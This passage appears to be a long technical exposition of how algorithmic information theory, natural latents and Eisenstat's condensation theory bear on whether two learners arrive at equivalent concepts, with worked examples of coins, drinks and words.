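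## Shortest programs and shared structure

The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they agree on the probability distribution over the observables. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single string of bits, such as a file of photographs, without using a probability distribution. The measure is how far a computer program can compress the string. The natural latents theorem has a version in this theory, which applies to learners that look for the shortest description of their data.

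### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts, on some fixed universal machine. A universal machine can run any program, and for most purposes it can be thought of as an ordinary programming language with unlimited memory. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, give the first ten billion digits of π as an example. The digits appear to be evenly distributed, so counting their frequencies doesn't help compress them, but a very short program can compute them from an infinite series. Most strings have no such short program. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand $n$-bit strings can be output by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

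The conditional complexity $K(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when it receives $x$ as input. It behaves much like conditional entropy:

$$K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x) + O(\log n)$$

The last term is an error of at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the strings. For long strings this is small compared with $n$, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The mutual information of two strings, $I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$, is the number of bits saved by describing them together.

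These quantities depend on the machine, but only up to a point. If $U$ and $V$ are universal machines, someone can write an interpreter for $V$ that runs on $U$ and put it in front of any program for $V$. This gives the invariance theorem:

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + C_{UV}$$

The constant $C_{UV}$ is the length of the interpreter, and it is the same for every $x$.

Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a method of prediction in the 1960s. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes it as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. A program of length $|p|$ starts with weight $2^{-|p|}$, so each extra bit of length halves the starting weight. As data arrive, weight shifts toward the programs that assigned those data a high probability.

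### A short program need not have recognisable parts

Suppose Alice and Bob have each found a shortest program for the same photographs on the same machine. Their programs must have the same length, but the theory doesn't determine how they are organised. A shortest program must look random, because if it contained a regularity, a shorter program could use that regularity to generate it and then run it. Neither program has to contain a block of code for trees, and if Alice's does, Bob's may not have a matching one.

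The two programs correspond as wholes because Alice can use hers to find Bob's. She runs her program to get the photographs, then runs all programs of the same length as Bob's until the right one outputs the photographs. She needs only the length of his program and its place in the order of halting, which take $O(\log K(x))$ bits to specify. This search treats each program as a single block, so it would succeed even if the two had no concepts in common. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, which was out by August 2024, gives conditions under which parts of the programs must correspond.

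### Natural latents for strings

The post considers strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each recording one object. A learner describes them with a common part $\Lambda$ and a separate remainder $\phi_i$ for each string, so that the machine outputs $x_i$ when it receives $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$. The probabilistic conditions then become conditions on length:

- Mediation: $\Lambda$ and all the remainders together are within $\epsilon$ bits of the shortest description of this form for all the strings.
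- Redundancy: for each string separately, $\Lambda'$ and $\phi'_i$ together are within $\epsilon'$ bits of the shortest description of this form for that string.

Mediation requires $\Lambda$ to contain anything that two strings share, because storing it in both remainders would waste space. Redundancy excludes from $\Lambda'$ anything that some string lacks, because including it would lengthen that string's description for no benefit. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. Mediation holds if $\Lambda$ contains the whole dataset and each remainder gives only its string's position in the dataset, and redundancy holds if $\Lambda'$ is empty.

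Wentworth and Lorell prove that if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then

$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O(\epsilon + \epsilon' + \log K(x))$$

where $x$ is the whole collection. If two strings each satisfy both conditions, a short program converts either one into the other. This is mutual determination, the strongest relation in the earlier table, with program length in place of entropy.

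The proof first converts both conditions into statements about complexity. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ still shared information given $\Lambda$, a description could save bits by exploiting it, so mediation makes $I(x_1 : x_2 \mid \Lambda)$ small. Under redundancy, $\Lambda'$ is part of a nearly shortest program for $x_i$. The search that finds Bob's program from the photographs also finds $\Lambda'$ from $x_i$, so $K(\Lambda' \mid x_i)$ is small. The argument of the previous section then works with $K$ in place of $H$, and gives, up to logarithmic terms,

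$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(x_1 : x_2 \mid \Lambda) + K(\Lambda' \mid x_1) + K(\Lambda' \mid x_2)$$

### Ordering an unfamiliar drink

The title of the post refers to a customer and a bartender who both use Solomonoff induction. The customer points at a stranger's glass and asks for "one of those". If the customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer may point at a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength. People avoid such mistakes without first exchanging thousands of labelled examples, and Wentworth and Lorell want to explain how.

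Suppose first that the bar serves only vodka. The bartender and the customer have both seen many shots, and each finds a natural latent over them. By the theorem, the two latents are nearly equivalent. The bartender makes a new shot by combining the latent with fresh random detail, and the customer's latent compresses the new shot just as well as it compressed the earlier ones.

With several kinds of drink, both parties look for a way to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has a natural latent that isn't empty and the groups share no information. In the post's example, drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one latent, drinks 3 and 4 another, and drinks 6 and 8 a third. At most one such division can exist, because two drinks that share information must go in the same group and two that share none must go in different groups. So if the customer points at drink 7, the bartender knows which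 group the customer means.

This assumes that both parties observe the same drinks and already divide the room into individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". Another problem is that real beer and wine share a lot, including water, alcohol and glasses, so they would end up in one group. Wentworth and Lorell respond by having both parties condition on background knowledge about drinks in general, which removes what all drinks share. The parties must then agree on that knowledge too, and Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most of it. Wentworth and Lorell have not worked out how approximation affects the division into groups. If beer and wine still share a few bits after conditioning, one party might ignore the overlap while the other merges the groups.

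A footnote in the post states that a string natural over a set of strings is also natural over any two or more of them. A reviewer doubted this because a smaller group may share more than the whole set does. For example, three drinks might share only the type of glass, while two of them also contain lemon. This is not a counterexample, because no string is natural over all three drinks. Mediation would require the string to include the lemon, and redundancy would forbid it.

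When a natural string does exist, the claim is correct. All the strings are independent given $\Lambda$, so any selection $S$ of them is too. Each string in the selection also determines $\Lambda$, so including $\Lambda$ in the description costs almost nothing extra:

$$K(x_S) \approx K(\Lambda) + \sum_{i \in S} K(x_i \mid \Lambda)$$

The right-hand side is the length of a description, and mediation requires that description to be nearly the shortest. The doubt would be justified for a string that satisfied only mediation. If $\Lambda$ mentioned lemon, it would be needlessly long for a selection of drinks that contained no lemon.

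### Shared information that no string contains

The theorem does not show that natural latents exist, though they do in simple cases. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) gives the example of two overlapping pieces of a long random string. Their mutual information is about the length of the overlap, and the overlap is a string that one can read off from either piece.

A reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* noted that the post had no rigorous examples and suggested a general recipe for them. Any complex program that halts on every input, when run on long random strings, should be a natural latent over its outputs. The recipe needs a further condition. If the program contains a random key and flips the bits of its input wherever the key has a one, each output looks completely random and reveals nothing about the key, so the program fails redundancy. If the program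 instead prints the key followed by the input, each output reveals the key and the recipe works.

Two strings can also share a great deal of information that no single string captures. *Information Distance* (2010) calls $z$ common information of $x$ and $y$ if both $K(z \mid x)$ and $K(z \mid y)$ are small, and notes that there may be very little of it even when the mutual information is large. Shen's example is a random point on a random line. The plane is finite, and its coordinates come from a number system with $2^n$ elements that allows addition, multiplication and division. With $n = 1000$, a line $y = ax + b$ takes 2,000 bits to describe, 1,000 each for $a$ and $b$, and a point also takes 2,000. But once the line is known, the point's first coordinate determines its second, so the two together take only 3,000 bits and therefore share 1,000.

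Suppose that some rule extracted those bits by giving a 1,000-bit label to every point and every line, with matching labels whenever the point lies on the line. The labels would sort the plane into $2^{1000}$ groups, each with about $2^{1000}$ points and $2^{1000}$ lines. There are about $2^{3000}$ pairs of a line and a point on it, and every one of them would have to fall inside a single group. However, two points determine a line, and this limits a group of $M$ points and $M$ lines to roughly $M^{1.5}$ pairs. All the groups together could hold only about $2^{2500}$ pairs, a tiny fraction of the total. Shen gives a general bound for such a point $a$ and line $b$:

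$$K(z) \le 2K(z \mid a) + 2K(z \mid b) + O(\log n)$$

Any $z$ that is easy to compute from either one therefore contains almost no information.

Alice could use the line as her latent, and Bob could use the point. Both choices satisfy mediation, because either one plus a 1,000-bit remainder describes the pair as briefly as possible. But Bob would need another 1,000 bits to work out Alice's latent. Shen credits this result to Andrej Muchnik and the earlier probabilistic version to Gács and Körner, who found the same failure in noisy pairs of bits. *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015) classes the pair of strings as stochastic, meaning it is a typical outcome of a simple random process.

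Mathematicians still do not know exactly how much of the shared information can be extracted if some error is acceptable. *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings* (Romashchenko, 2025) studies a string of about $1.5n$ bits that the point and the line together determine completely, while either one alone leaves $0.5n$ bits of it unknown. Such a string exists if the number system contains a smaller number system whose size is the square root of the larger one's, but not if the number of elements in the system is prime. The complexities of the point, the line and the pair are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine what the point and the line have in common.

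### Minds that run on different machines

The customer and the bartender use the same universal machine. Wentworth and Lorell say that one can allow for different machines by adding the number of bits needed to simulate one on the other to $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$. This number can be large compared with the length of a concept's description. If an interpreter takes 100,000 bits and the latent for vodka takes 20,000, the bound allows more than 100,000 bits for translating a string that could be written out in full in 20,000. Even on one machine, the logarithmic term causes a similar problem for concepts with very short descriptions, so the theorem is informative only about concepts with fairly long ones.

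Different Solomonoff priors converge in their predictions as data accumulate, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Defenders of Solomonoff induction often argue from this that the choice of machine matters less with more data. But Alice and Bob already agreed on predictions at the start. More photographs of vodka do not shorten the interpreter and may not lengthen the latent, so the choice of machine may still matter as much for the latent.

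Shared background knowledge could shorten the interpreter between two minds' languages. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) describes a proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure programs relative to all the information that already exists at some vantage point. If two minds had access to a large library that explained both their languages, the interpreter would take few additional bits. This seems plausible for two networks trained on the internet, but less so for minds with little shared history.

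### Uncomputability

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one existed, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a million bits, but a string that a short program can print has low complexity. Gregory Chaitin proved a related theorem that for any formal system of mathematics, there is a constant $L$ such that the system cannot prove $K(x) > L$ for any particular string $x$. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts $L$ at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

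Verifying that a latent is natural requires showing that certain descriptions are nearly the shortest possible. Chaitin's theorem rules this out for data the size of a photograph. An experimenter could refute a proposed latent by finding a shorter description, but could never fully confirm one. Neth argues that replacing Solomonoff's prior with a computable approximation brings back the problem of machine dependence, because such approximations do not always converge.

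Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. The short program that converts Alice's latent into Bob's might have to search through an astronomical number of other programs first. Encrypting a file with a 256-bit key changes its complexity by little more than 256 bits, even though nobody could read the encrypted file without the key. Correspondence in this sense is therefore even further from a usable translation than correspondence between probabilistic latents is.

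### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide the description of a single string into structure and noise. A model of $x$ is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. A two-part code first describes $S$ and then gives the position of $x$ in a list of the members of $S$:

$$K(x) \le K(S) + \log_2 |S| + O(1)$$

If $S$ contains every string of the same length as $x$, the model captures only the length, and if $S$ contains only $x$, the model includes all the noise. For a million-bit string $x$ in which a random tenth of the bits are ones, a better model is the set of all million-bit strings with the same number of ones. Describing this set takes a few dozen bits beyond some fixed overhead, and specifying $x$'s position in it takes about 469,000 more. For nearly all such strings, the total is close to $K(x)$, which makes the model sufficient in Kolmogorov's sense.

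Kolmogorov's structure function gives the size of the best model available for each level of complexity $\alpha$:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_{S \ni x} \{\log_2 |S| : K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

In the example, the function drops from 1,000,000 bits to about 469,000 almost at once. After that, each extra bit of model copies one more bit of noise, which halves the set and lowers the function by one bit. The minimal sufficient model is at the bottom of the steep drop. Its complexity is roughly the string's sophistication, a measure Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988. Sophistication is low both for a string of zeros and for pure noise, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is greatest for noise.

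Some strings have several drops, which Bédard and Bergeron propose as a definition of emergence. Such a string has several good summaries at different levels of detail, so two learners with different limits on model size might stop at different summaries of the same data without either making a mistake.

Natural latents resemble minimal sufficient models, with $\Lambda$ corresponding to the set and $\phi_i$ to the position. But natural latents separate shared information from private information, while minimal sufficient models separate structure from noise. If two files begin with the same thousand random digits and are otherwise unrelated noise, those digits are the natural latent. Each file has almost no sophistication, because the digits have no pattern. Conversely, an elaborate pattern that appears in only one file adds to that file's sophistication but not to the latent.

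*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the structure that appears only when two parts are combined. It defines this structure as $K(m_x \mid m_a, m_b)$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the best models of the parts and $m_x$ is the best model of the whole. In the main example, two program fragments each contain the same block of code once, so turning the block into a reusable function is worthwhile only when the fragments are joined. If both fragments already rely on the same large library, joining them creates almost no new structure, though a natural latent over the two would contain the library.

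### Whether training finds short programs

The string theorem would be relevant to neural networks if training tended to find something like short programs. Networks often have enough parameters to memorise random data, yet they usually generalise well from real data. A popular explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to select simple functions among the many that fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys this work and finds no proof connecting the simplicity of an individual model to how well it generalises. Classical learning theory does prove a connection, but for the simplicity of a whole class of models. The survey also reports an argument that the bias comes from a common activation function, the ReLU, and suits image classification better than tables of data. If that is right, networks with different components may be biased towards different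 simple functions.

Musat proves a direct link between the size of a network's weights and program length. The result concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and so can run any program, with weights that are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes a function $f$,

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

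where $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to the power $p$, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. The left side is at least the number of non-zero weights. The division by $\log_2 K(f)$ arises because each non-zero weight can store that many bits through its position in the network. If the limiting formula held exactly, a function with a shortest program of a million bits would need a value of about 50,000.

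Weight decay, a standard training technique, pushes weights toward zero, so Musat's theorem gives a reason to expect it to favour short programs. But the theorem describes the best possible network and does not show that training finds it. Musat's preliminary investigation also suggests that drawing weights at random from a common distribution, such as a Gaussian, is unlikely to favour the same functions as Solomonoff induction. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* makes the broader claim, with what it calls "a lot of hand waving", that gradient descent roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. *From SLT to AIT* derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks, which holds even when the test data differ from the training data. Even if training did find shortest programs, these results would not show whether two networks organised them into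 the same parts.

Prequential coding measures how well a network compresses data without listing the network's weights. A learner predicts each item from the previous ones, encodes it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p is the probability it gave the item, and then updates. For example, if a predictor gives heads a probability of $(i+1)/(i+2)$ after $i$ heads in a row, ten heads take $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits instead of 10. A receiver with the same learning algorithm can repeat the updates and decode everything, so the total number of bits plus the length of the algorithm is an upper bound on $K(x)$.

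Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that this total is exactly the loss that sequence models minimise when they train to predict the next item. They argue that such training favours models that fit simple rules to the examples in their prompt. They also found that current models can underfit and fail on new kinds of task, so they fall short of the ideal compressor.

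Finzi and colleagues change the ideal by limiting the learner's computing time. They choose the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest two-part description of the data among programs that run within a time limit $T$. The length of $P^*$ is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with that much time can extract. The expected length of the rest of the description is the time-bounded entropy. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy, although a short program produces it. The encrypted file from earlier would also look like noise by this measure, which is much closer to how a real network would treat it.

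A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates track how well networks perform on data unlike their training data. An estimate in bits can't show whether two networks learned the same structure, but the definition implies that they might not if they have different limits on computation. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules update a grid of cells, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. A learner with unlimited time can predict the grid by applying the rules to every cell, but a learner with less time does better to recognise gliders and track where they go. A shortest program for the grid's history may therefore contain no part for gliders, while networks with similar limits on computation would benefit from learning them.

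## Condensation: agreement about many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, but a useful model of the world contains many latents, and some concern more of the world than others. In a landscape photograph, the weather affects every patch, a tree affects some patches, and one branch of the tree affects only a few. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a theory, called condensation, of how to organise information into such latents. Its main theorems give conditions under which two people who organise the same information well must end up with roughly the same concepts.

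### Reading less instead of storing less

Eisenstat wants to organise information so that someone can answer any set of questions by reading as little as possible, regardless of how much space the whole collection takes up. A compressed file is short, but a reader usually has to decompress all of it to learn anything from it. A shortest program has the same drawback, since it need not have separate parts for separate subjects.

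Demski (2025), in the review *Condensation*, describes an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations. For a visitor with questions about both subjects, the clerk fetches the same explanation twice. Moving the explanation to a third notebook, labeled for both subjects, avoids the repetition. Labeling that notebook for medieval history as well would be a mistake, because the clerk would then fetch it for historians who have no use for it.

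Demski's follow-up post, *Condensation and Relevance*, calls the resulting property local relevance, meaning that a small part of the record is enough to answer a typical question. Ordinary written numbers have this property, since you can tell whether a number is negative by checking for a minus sign, whereas a guest judging the mood of a party has to combine many faint cues.

### Scopes and scores

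Let the observables be $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Eisenstat's latent variable models have one latent $Y_A$ for every non-empty set $A$ of observables. The set $A$ is the latent's scope, and it corresponds to the labels on a notebook. Most of these latents are usually constant and carry no information. The rebuilding condition requires that, for each $i$, the latents whose scopes include $X_i$ together determine $X_i$ exactly.

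To answer a set of questions $Q$, someone reads every latent whose scope overlaps $Q$. The simple score is the total entropy of those latents:

$$\sigma(Q) = \sum_{A \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(Y_A)$$

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools. Three words are then drawn independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Each word has two bits of entropy, one for the topic and one for the choice within the topic. All three words together have four bits, one for the shared topic and one for each of the three choices.

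One option is to store each raw word separately, with only that word as its scope. Another is to compress everything into a single four-bit block. A third is to store the topic once, with all three words as its scope, plus one further bit for each word. Kirchner also considers a mistaken organisation in which the topic's scope is only words 2 and 3. The latent for word 1 must then contain its own copy of the topic to meet the rebuilding condition. The table shows how many bits each organisation uses.

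| Question | Lowest possible | Raw words | Single block | Topic with scope 1, 2, 3 | Topic with scope 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The single block is perfect compression but wasteful for anyone who wants only one word. Raw words work well for questions about one word, but they repeat the topic in every other case. Only the organisation that places the topic at its correct scope reaches the minimum for every question.

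The minimum is the joint entropy of the answers, $H(X_Q)$. Joint entropy is a lower bound on the average length of a code for several variables, as Harwood explains in *Condensation* (2026), a close reading of Eisenstat's definitions. The latents someone reads determine the answers, so they can't contain less information than the answers.

The simple score is sometimes too pessimistic. Whenever a latent's scope overlaps the question, any latent with a wider scope that includes the first one overlaps it too, so the reader always has the wider latents to hand. The narrower latents can therefore rely on them, just as a book on fluid mechanics can assume that its readers know differential equations. The conditioned score allows for this:

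$$\chi(Q) = \sum_{A \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(Y_A \mid Y_{\supsetneq A})$$

Here $Y_{\supsetneq A}$ stands for all the latents whose scopes include $A$ and at least one more observable.

Suppose a coin is drawn from the bag described earlier, in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, and is flipped in two batches of ten. One latent is the type of coin, with both batches as its scope, and two more latents are the raw results of each batch. For a question about the first batch, the simple score is 1 bit for the type plus 5.69 bits for the flips. The conditioned score includes only 4.69 bits for the flips, because knowing the type makes them more predictable. Its total is 5.69 bits, which is only about 0.003 bits more than the joint entropy of the ten flips. Recording whether each flip landed on the coin's favoured side, instead of the raw results, would achieve the same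 saving under the simple score.

### When perfect condensation is possible

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every question. We can see what this requires by splitting the excess into two parts. If $R_Q$ stands for all the latents that someone reads to answer $Q$, then

$$\chi(Q) - H(X_Q) = \Big[\chi(Q) - H(R_Q)\Big] + H(R_Q \mid X_Q)$$

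The bracket is zero when the latents depend on one another only through wider latents. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the latents given the answers. Neither part can be negative, so in a perfect condensation both must be zero for every $Q$.

Eisenstat sets two conditions for a perfect condensation. First, each observable in a latent's scope must determine the latent on its own, as the word "dog" determines the topic. Second, once the latents with wider scopes are known, a latent must be independent of every other latent except those whose scopes lie inside its own. These conditions resemble redundancy and mediation, but they apply to every latent in the system.

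A small change to the words makes a perfect organisation impossible. Suppose the topics are animals, with "cat" and "crane", and machines, with "saw" and "crane", so that "crane" no longer identifies the topic. If the topic is stored separately, a question about one word takes 2 bits, and a question about all three takes 4. The minimums are 1.5 and 3.875. Storing only the raw words takes 1.5 bits for one word and 4.5 for all three, so each organisation is better for some questions. No organisation is perfect because a latent that could be determined from any one word would have the same value for "cat", "crane" and "saw", and a constant can't explain why the words are related.

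Some distributions don't allow even a good approximation. Demski traces this to the fact that interaction information, a measure of what three variables share, can be negative. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $X_3$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a latent with a scope of two or more can be recovered from each bit in its scope only if it is constant. But storing the bits separately takes 3 bits, and the minimum is 2 because any two determine the third. Approximation helps only a little. If no question takes more than $\delta$ bits above its minimum, the shared latents can save at most $6\delta$ bits in total, so $3 - 6\delta \le 2 + \delta$. At least one question must then take at least 1/7 of a bit more than its minimum, whatever latents one chooses.

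Some datasets fall between these extremes and have good but imperfect condensations. An example is 36 points in the plane that form four clusters of similar shape, arranged in two pairs. A program could generate the points one by one, using all the earlier points to predict the next. This is optimal for someone who wants all 36 points. But the randomness behind the first point influences every later one, so someone who wants only the last point has to read everything. A better condensation has one latent for the shape of the clusters, one for the location of each pair, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for each point's offset from its centre. Its score is still not perfect, because one point shows only roughly where its cluster's centre is. The score gets closer to perfect as the clusters become tighter relative to the distances between them.

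### What two perfect condensations share

Suppose Alice has a perfect condensation with latents $Y_A$, and Bob has a perfect condensation of the same observables with latents $Z_A$. Let $Y_{\supseteq A}$ stand for all of Alice's latents whose scopes include every observable in $A$, and define $Z_{\supseteq A}$ in the same way for Bob. Eisenstat proves that for every set $A$,

$$H(Y_{\supseteq A} \mid Z_{\supseteq A}) = H(Z_{\supseteq A} \mid Y_{\supseteq A}) = 0$$

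So Alice's and Bob's latents at and above each scope must contain the same information. Each person's collection of latents therefore determines the other's, and this mutual determination holds for many collections at once.

The reasoning uses the earlier theorem that a mediator determines any redundant latent. When $A$ is the set of the three words, any one word determines Alice's latents in $Y_{\supseteq A}$. Bob can rebuild word 1 from his latents whose scopes include it, so those latents determine $Y_{\supseteq A}$, and the same holds for word 2. Because Bob's condensation is perfect, these two collections of latents are independent given the latents they share, which are the ones with both words in their scopes. The shared latents therefore mediate between the two collections, and $Y_{\supseteq A}$ is redundant over both collections, so the shared latents determine it. Repeating the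 step with word 3 shows that Bob's latents with all three words in their scopes determine $Y_{\supseteq A}$.

The theorem compares whole collections of latents rather than matching latents one to one. Suppose that Alice's latent for word 1 records whether the word is first or second in her list for the topic. Bob's does the same, but his list of tools is in the opposite order. Both condensations are perfect, yet Alice's bit and Bob's bit are statistically independent, since they agree for animals and disagree for tools. Alice's bit can be converted into Bob's only if the topic is known, which is why the collections include the wider latents.

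Demski reports that Eisenstat thinks agents can share concepts without there being one universally correct set. The theorem gives a more objective result than this view suggests, because any perfect condensation determines the information at and above each scope in every other perfect condensation.

### The approximate objectivity theorem

Real condensations are seldom perfect, so the more useful result is Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8, the objectivity theorem, which Kirchner numbers 5.8. It bounds Alice's uncertainty when she tries to recover one of her latents from Bob's. Call her latent $W$, and choose some groups of observables $B_1, \dots, B_m$. Let $R_k$ be Bob's latents whose scopes overlap $B_k$, and let $C_k$ be those whose scopes overlap every group from $B_1$ to $B_k$. Applying the mediator theorem once for each group after the first gives a bound of this form:

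$$H(W \mid C_m) \le \sum_{k=1}^{m} H(W \mid X_{B_k}) + \sum_{k=2}^{m} I(C_{k-1}; R_k \mid C_k)$$

The terms in the first sum measure how poorly Alice's latent can be inferred from each group of observables. If a group provides little information about $W$, Bob might have explained that group without using anything like $W$. The terms in the second sum measure how dependent Bob's latents remain given the ones they have in common. If Bob's latents for two groups share information that no latent with a wider scope contains, Alice's concept could be in that shared information instead of in $C_m$.

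For example, take 20 flips of one coin from the bag and let $W$ be the type of coin. If each group is a single flip, even two groups give a bound of 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the type has only one bit of entropy. If the groups are the first ten flips and the last ten, and Bob's latents have the right independence, the latents whose scopes include flips from both halves determine the type to within about 0.006 bits.

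Larger groups can bring narrow latents into the collection. For example, if Bob has a latent that concerns only flips 10 and 11, its scope overlaps both halves, so $C_2$ includes it. Alice can exclude this latent by adding a third group that avoids those two flips, since $C_3$ contains only latents that overlap all three groups. The other 18 flips still reveal the type very well, so this adds little to the first sum, though it adds another term to the second. In general, Alice can exclude one of Bob's latents without adding much to the first sum if the observables outside its scope are enough to reveal $W$. When they aren't, Bob's neighbouring concepts may contain part of hers, and the theorem can only place her concept in a larger collection of his latents.

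Like the theorem about natural latents, this one does not limit how long the translation would take to compute.

### Natural latents as small condensations

A natural latent over several observables leads directly to a condensation with only two levels. Let $\Lambda$ be the natural latent, and suppose that its mediation error and its redundancy error for each observable are all at most $\epsilon$. Give $\Lambda$ the widest possible scope, store each observable as a latent of its own, and leave everything else constant. For any question $Q$, the conditioned score is

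$$H(\Lambda) + \sum_{i \in Q} H(X_i \mid \Lambda) = H(X_Q) + H(\Lambda \mid X_Q) + \Big[\sum_{i \in Q} H(X_i \mid \Lambda) - H(X_Q \mid \Lambda)\Big]$$

The middle term on the right is at most the redundancy error, since even one observable in $Q$ nearly determines $\Lambda$. The bracket measures how much the observables still share given $\Lambda$, which is the mediation error. So every question requires at most $2\epsilon$ bits more than the minimum.

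This conversion makes the earlier agreement theorem a special case. If Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent over the same observables, each can build a perfect condensation from it. The natural latents are at the widest scope, with nothing above them, so the condensation theorem implies that each determines the other. The two theorems share most of their proof, since one step of the condensation argument is the theorem about mediators. Condensation adds a way to repeat that step when there are latents at many scopes.

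Conversely, a condensation usually contains several natural latents. Suppose every question takes at most $\epsilon$ bits more than necessary. Then, for any selection of observables, conditioning on all the latents that contribute to at least two of them makes the selected observables nearly independent, with a mediation error of at most $\epsilon$. This is because each remaining latent contributes to only one of the selected observables.

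However, the collection satisfies only a weaker form of redundancy. If we leave out any one of the selected observables, we can recover the collection from the rest with an uncertainty of at most $\epsilon$, but we can't necessarily recover it from a single observable. For example, suppose another latent affects only words 1 and 2, such as whether both are singular or plural. From word 3 we can recover the topic but not the grammatical number. If we leave out any one word, at least one of words 1 and 2 remains, so we can still recover both the topic and the number.

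Any one observable in the selection nearly determines the latents that contribute to every observable in it. These latents are also an approximate mediator, and so a natural latent in the full sense, if the latents that contribute to some but not all of the selected observables add little further information. In the example with plurals, the topic alone is a natural latent over words 1 and 3, but not over all three words, because words 1 and 2 also share their number. Over words 1 and 2, the natural latent is the topic together with the number. This answers part of an objection to the single-latent theorem, which could show that "tree" was somewhere in Bob's state but not that he had organised it separately from the weather. If Bob has a good condensation, concepts with sufficiently different scopes have separate places in it.

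### Almost perfect condensation

A good conditioned score is a demanding requirement, because it covers questions about single observables. With 20 separate coin flips, someone who asks about one flip has to read the type of coin and then the flip, at a total cost of 1.47 bits for an answer that contains only one. Yet the objectivity theorem works well for those flips when we group them. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed almost perfect condensation, a set of conditions closer to what the theorem actually needs. For a threshold $k$ and a small error $\epsilon$, they are roughly as follows:

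- The number of latents that aren't constant stays below a fixed limit.
- Any group of observables that includes more than $k$ members of a latent's scope determines the latent to within $\epsilon$ bits.
- Take two collections of latents, each of which includes every latent wider than its members. Given the latents they have in common, the collections share at most $\epsilon$ bits.

Eisenstat's example uses a large set of biased dice. Each observable is the total from rolling two of the dice, and each die contributes to many totals. One total gives very little information about either die, but a large enough group of totals reveals the biases. For suitable numbers of dice and rolls, the biases, together with a latent for the private detail in each total, form an almost perfect condensation. They would do badly on the conditioned score, because answering a question about one total requires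 reading the complete biases of two dice.

The converse does hold. If the conditioned score is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum for every question, the second and third conditions follow, even with $k = 0$. So almost perfect condensation covers more cases than good scores do, but it is less closely tied to the idea of reading as little as possible.

How well Alice's latents match Bob's depends on how distinct their scopes are. Latents are well separated if, for any two of them, at least one has more than $k$ observables in its scope that the other lacks. (Latents for single observables are exempt from part of this condition.) Eisenstat describes three cases, without publishing full proofs:

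| Almost perfect condensations | How the latents correspond |
|---|---|
| Both well separated | One latent of Alice's matches one of Bob's, with each approximately determining the other in the sense of the objectivity theorem |
| Only Alice's well separated | Bob's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one of Alice's latents |
| Neither well separated | A small set of Bob's latents approximately determines each of Alice's, and vice versa |

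Latents are hard to separate well in a photograph. For example, the latents for a tree and one of its branches can be distinct if a few glimpses of the rest of the tree are enough to infer its overall shape. But if the branch is a large part of the tree, a viewer who never sees the branch doesn't know the tree's shape, and information about the two gets mixed. The theory works better when there is a large gap between scales than when they range smoothly.

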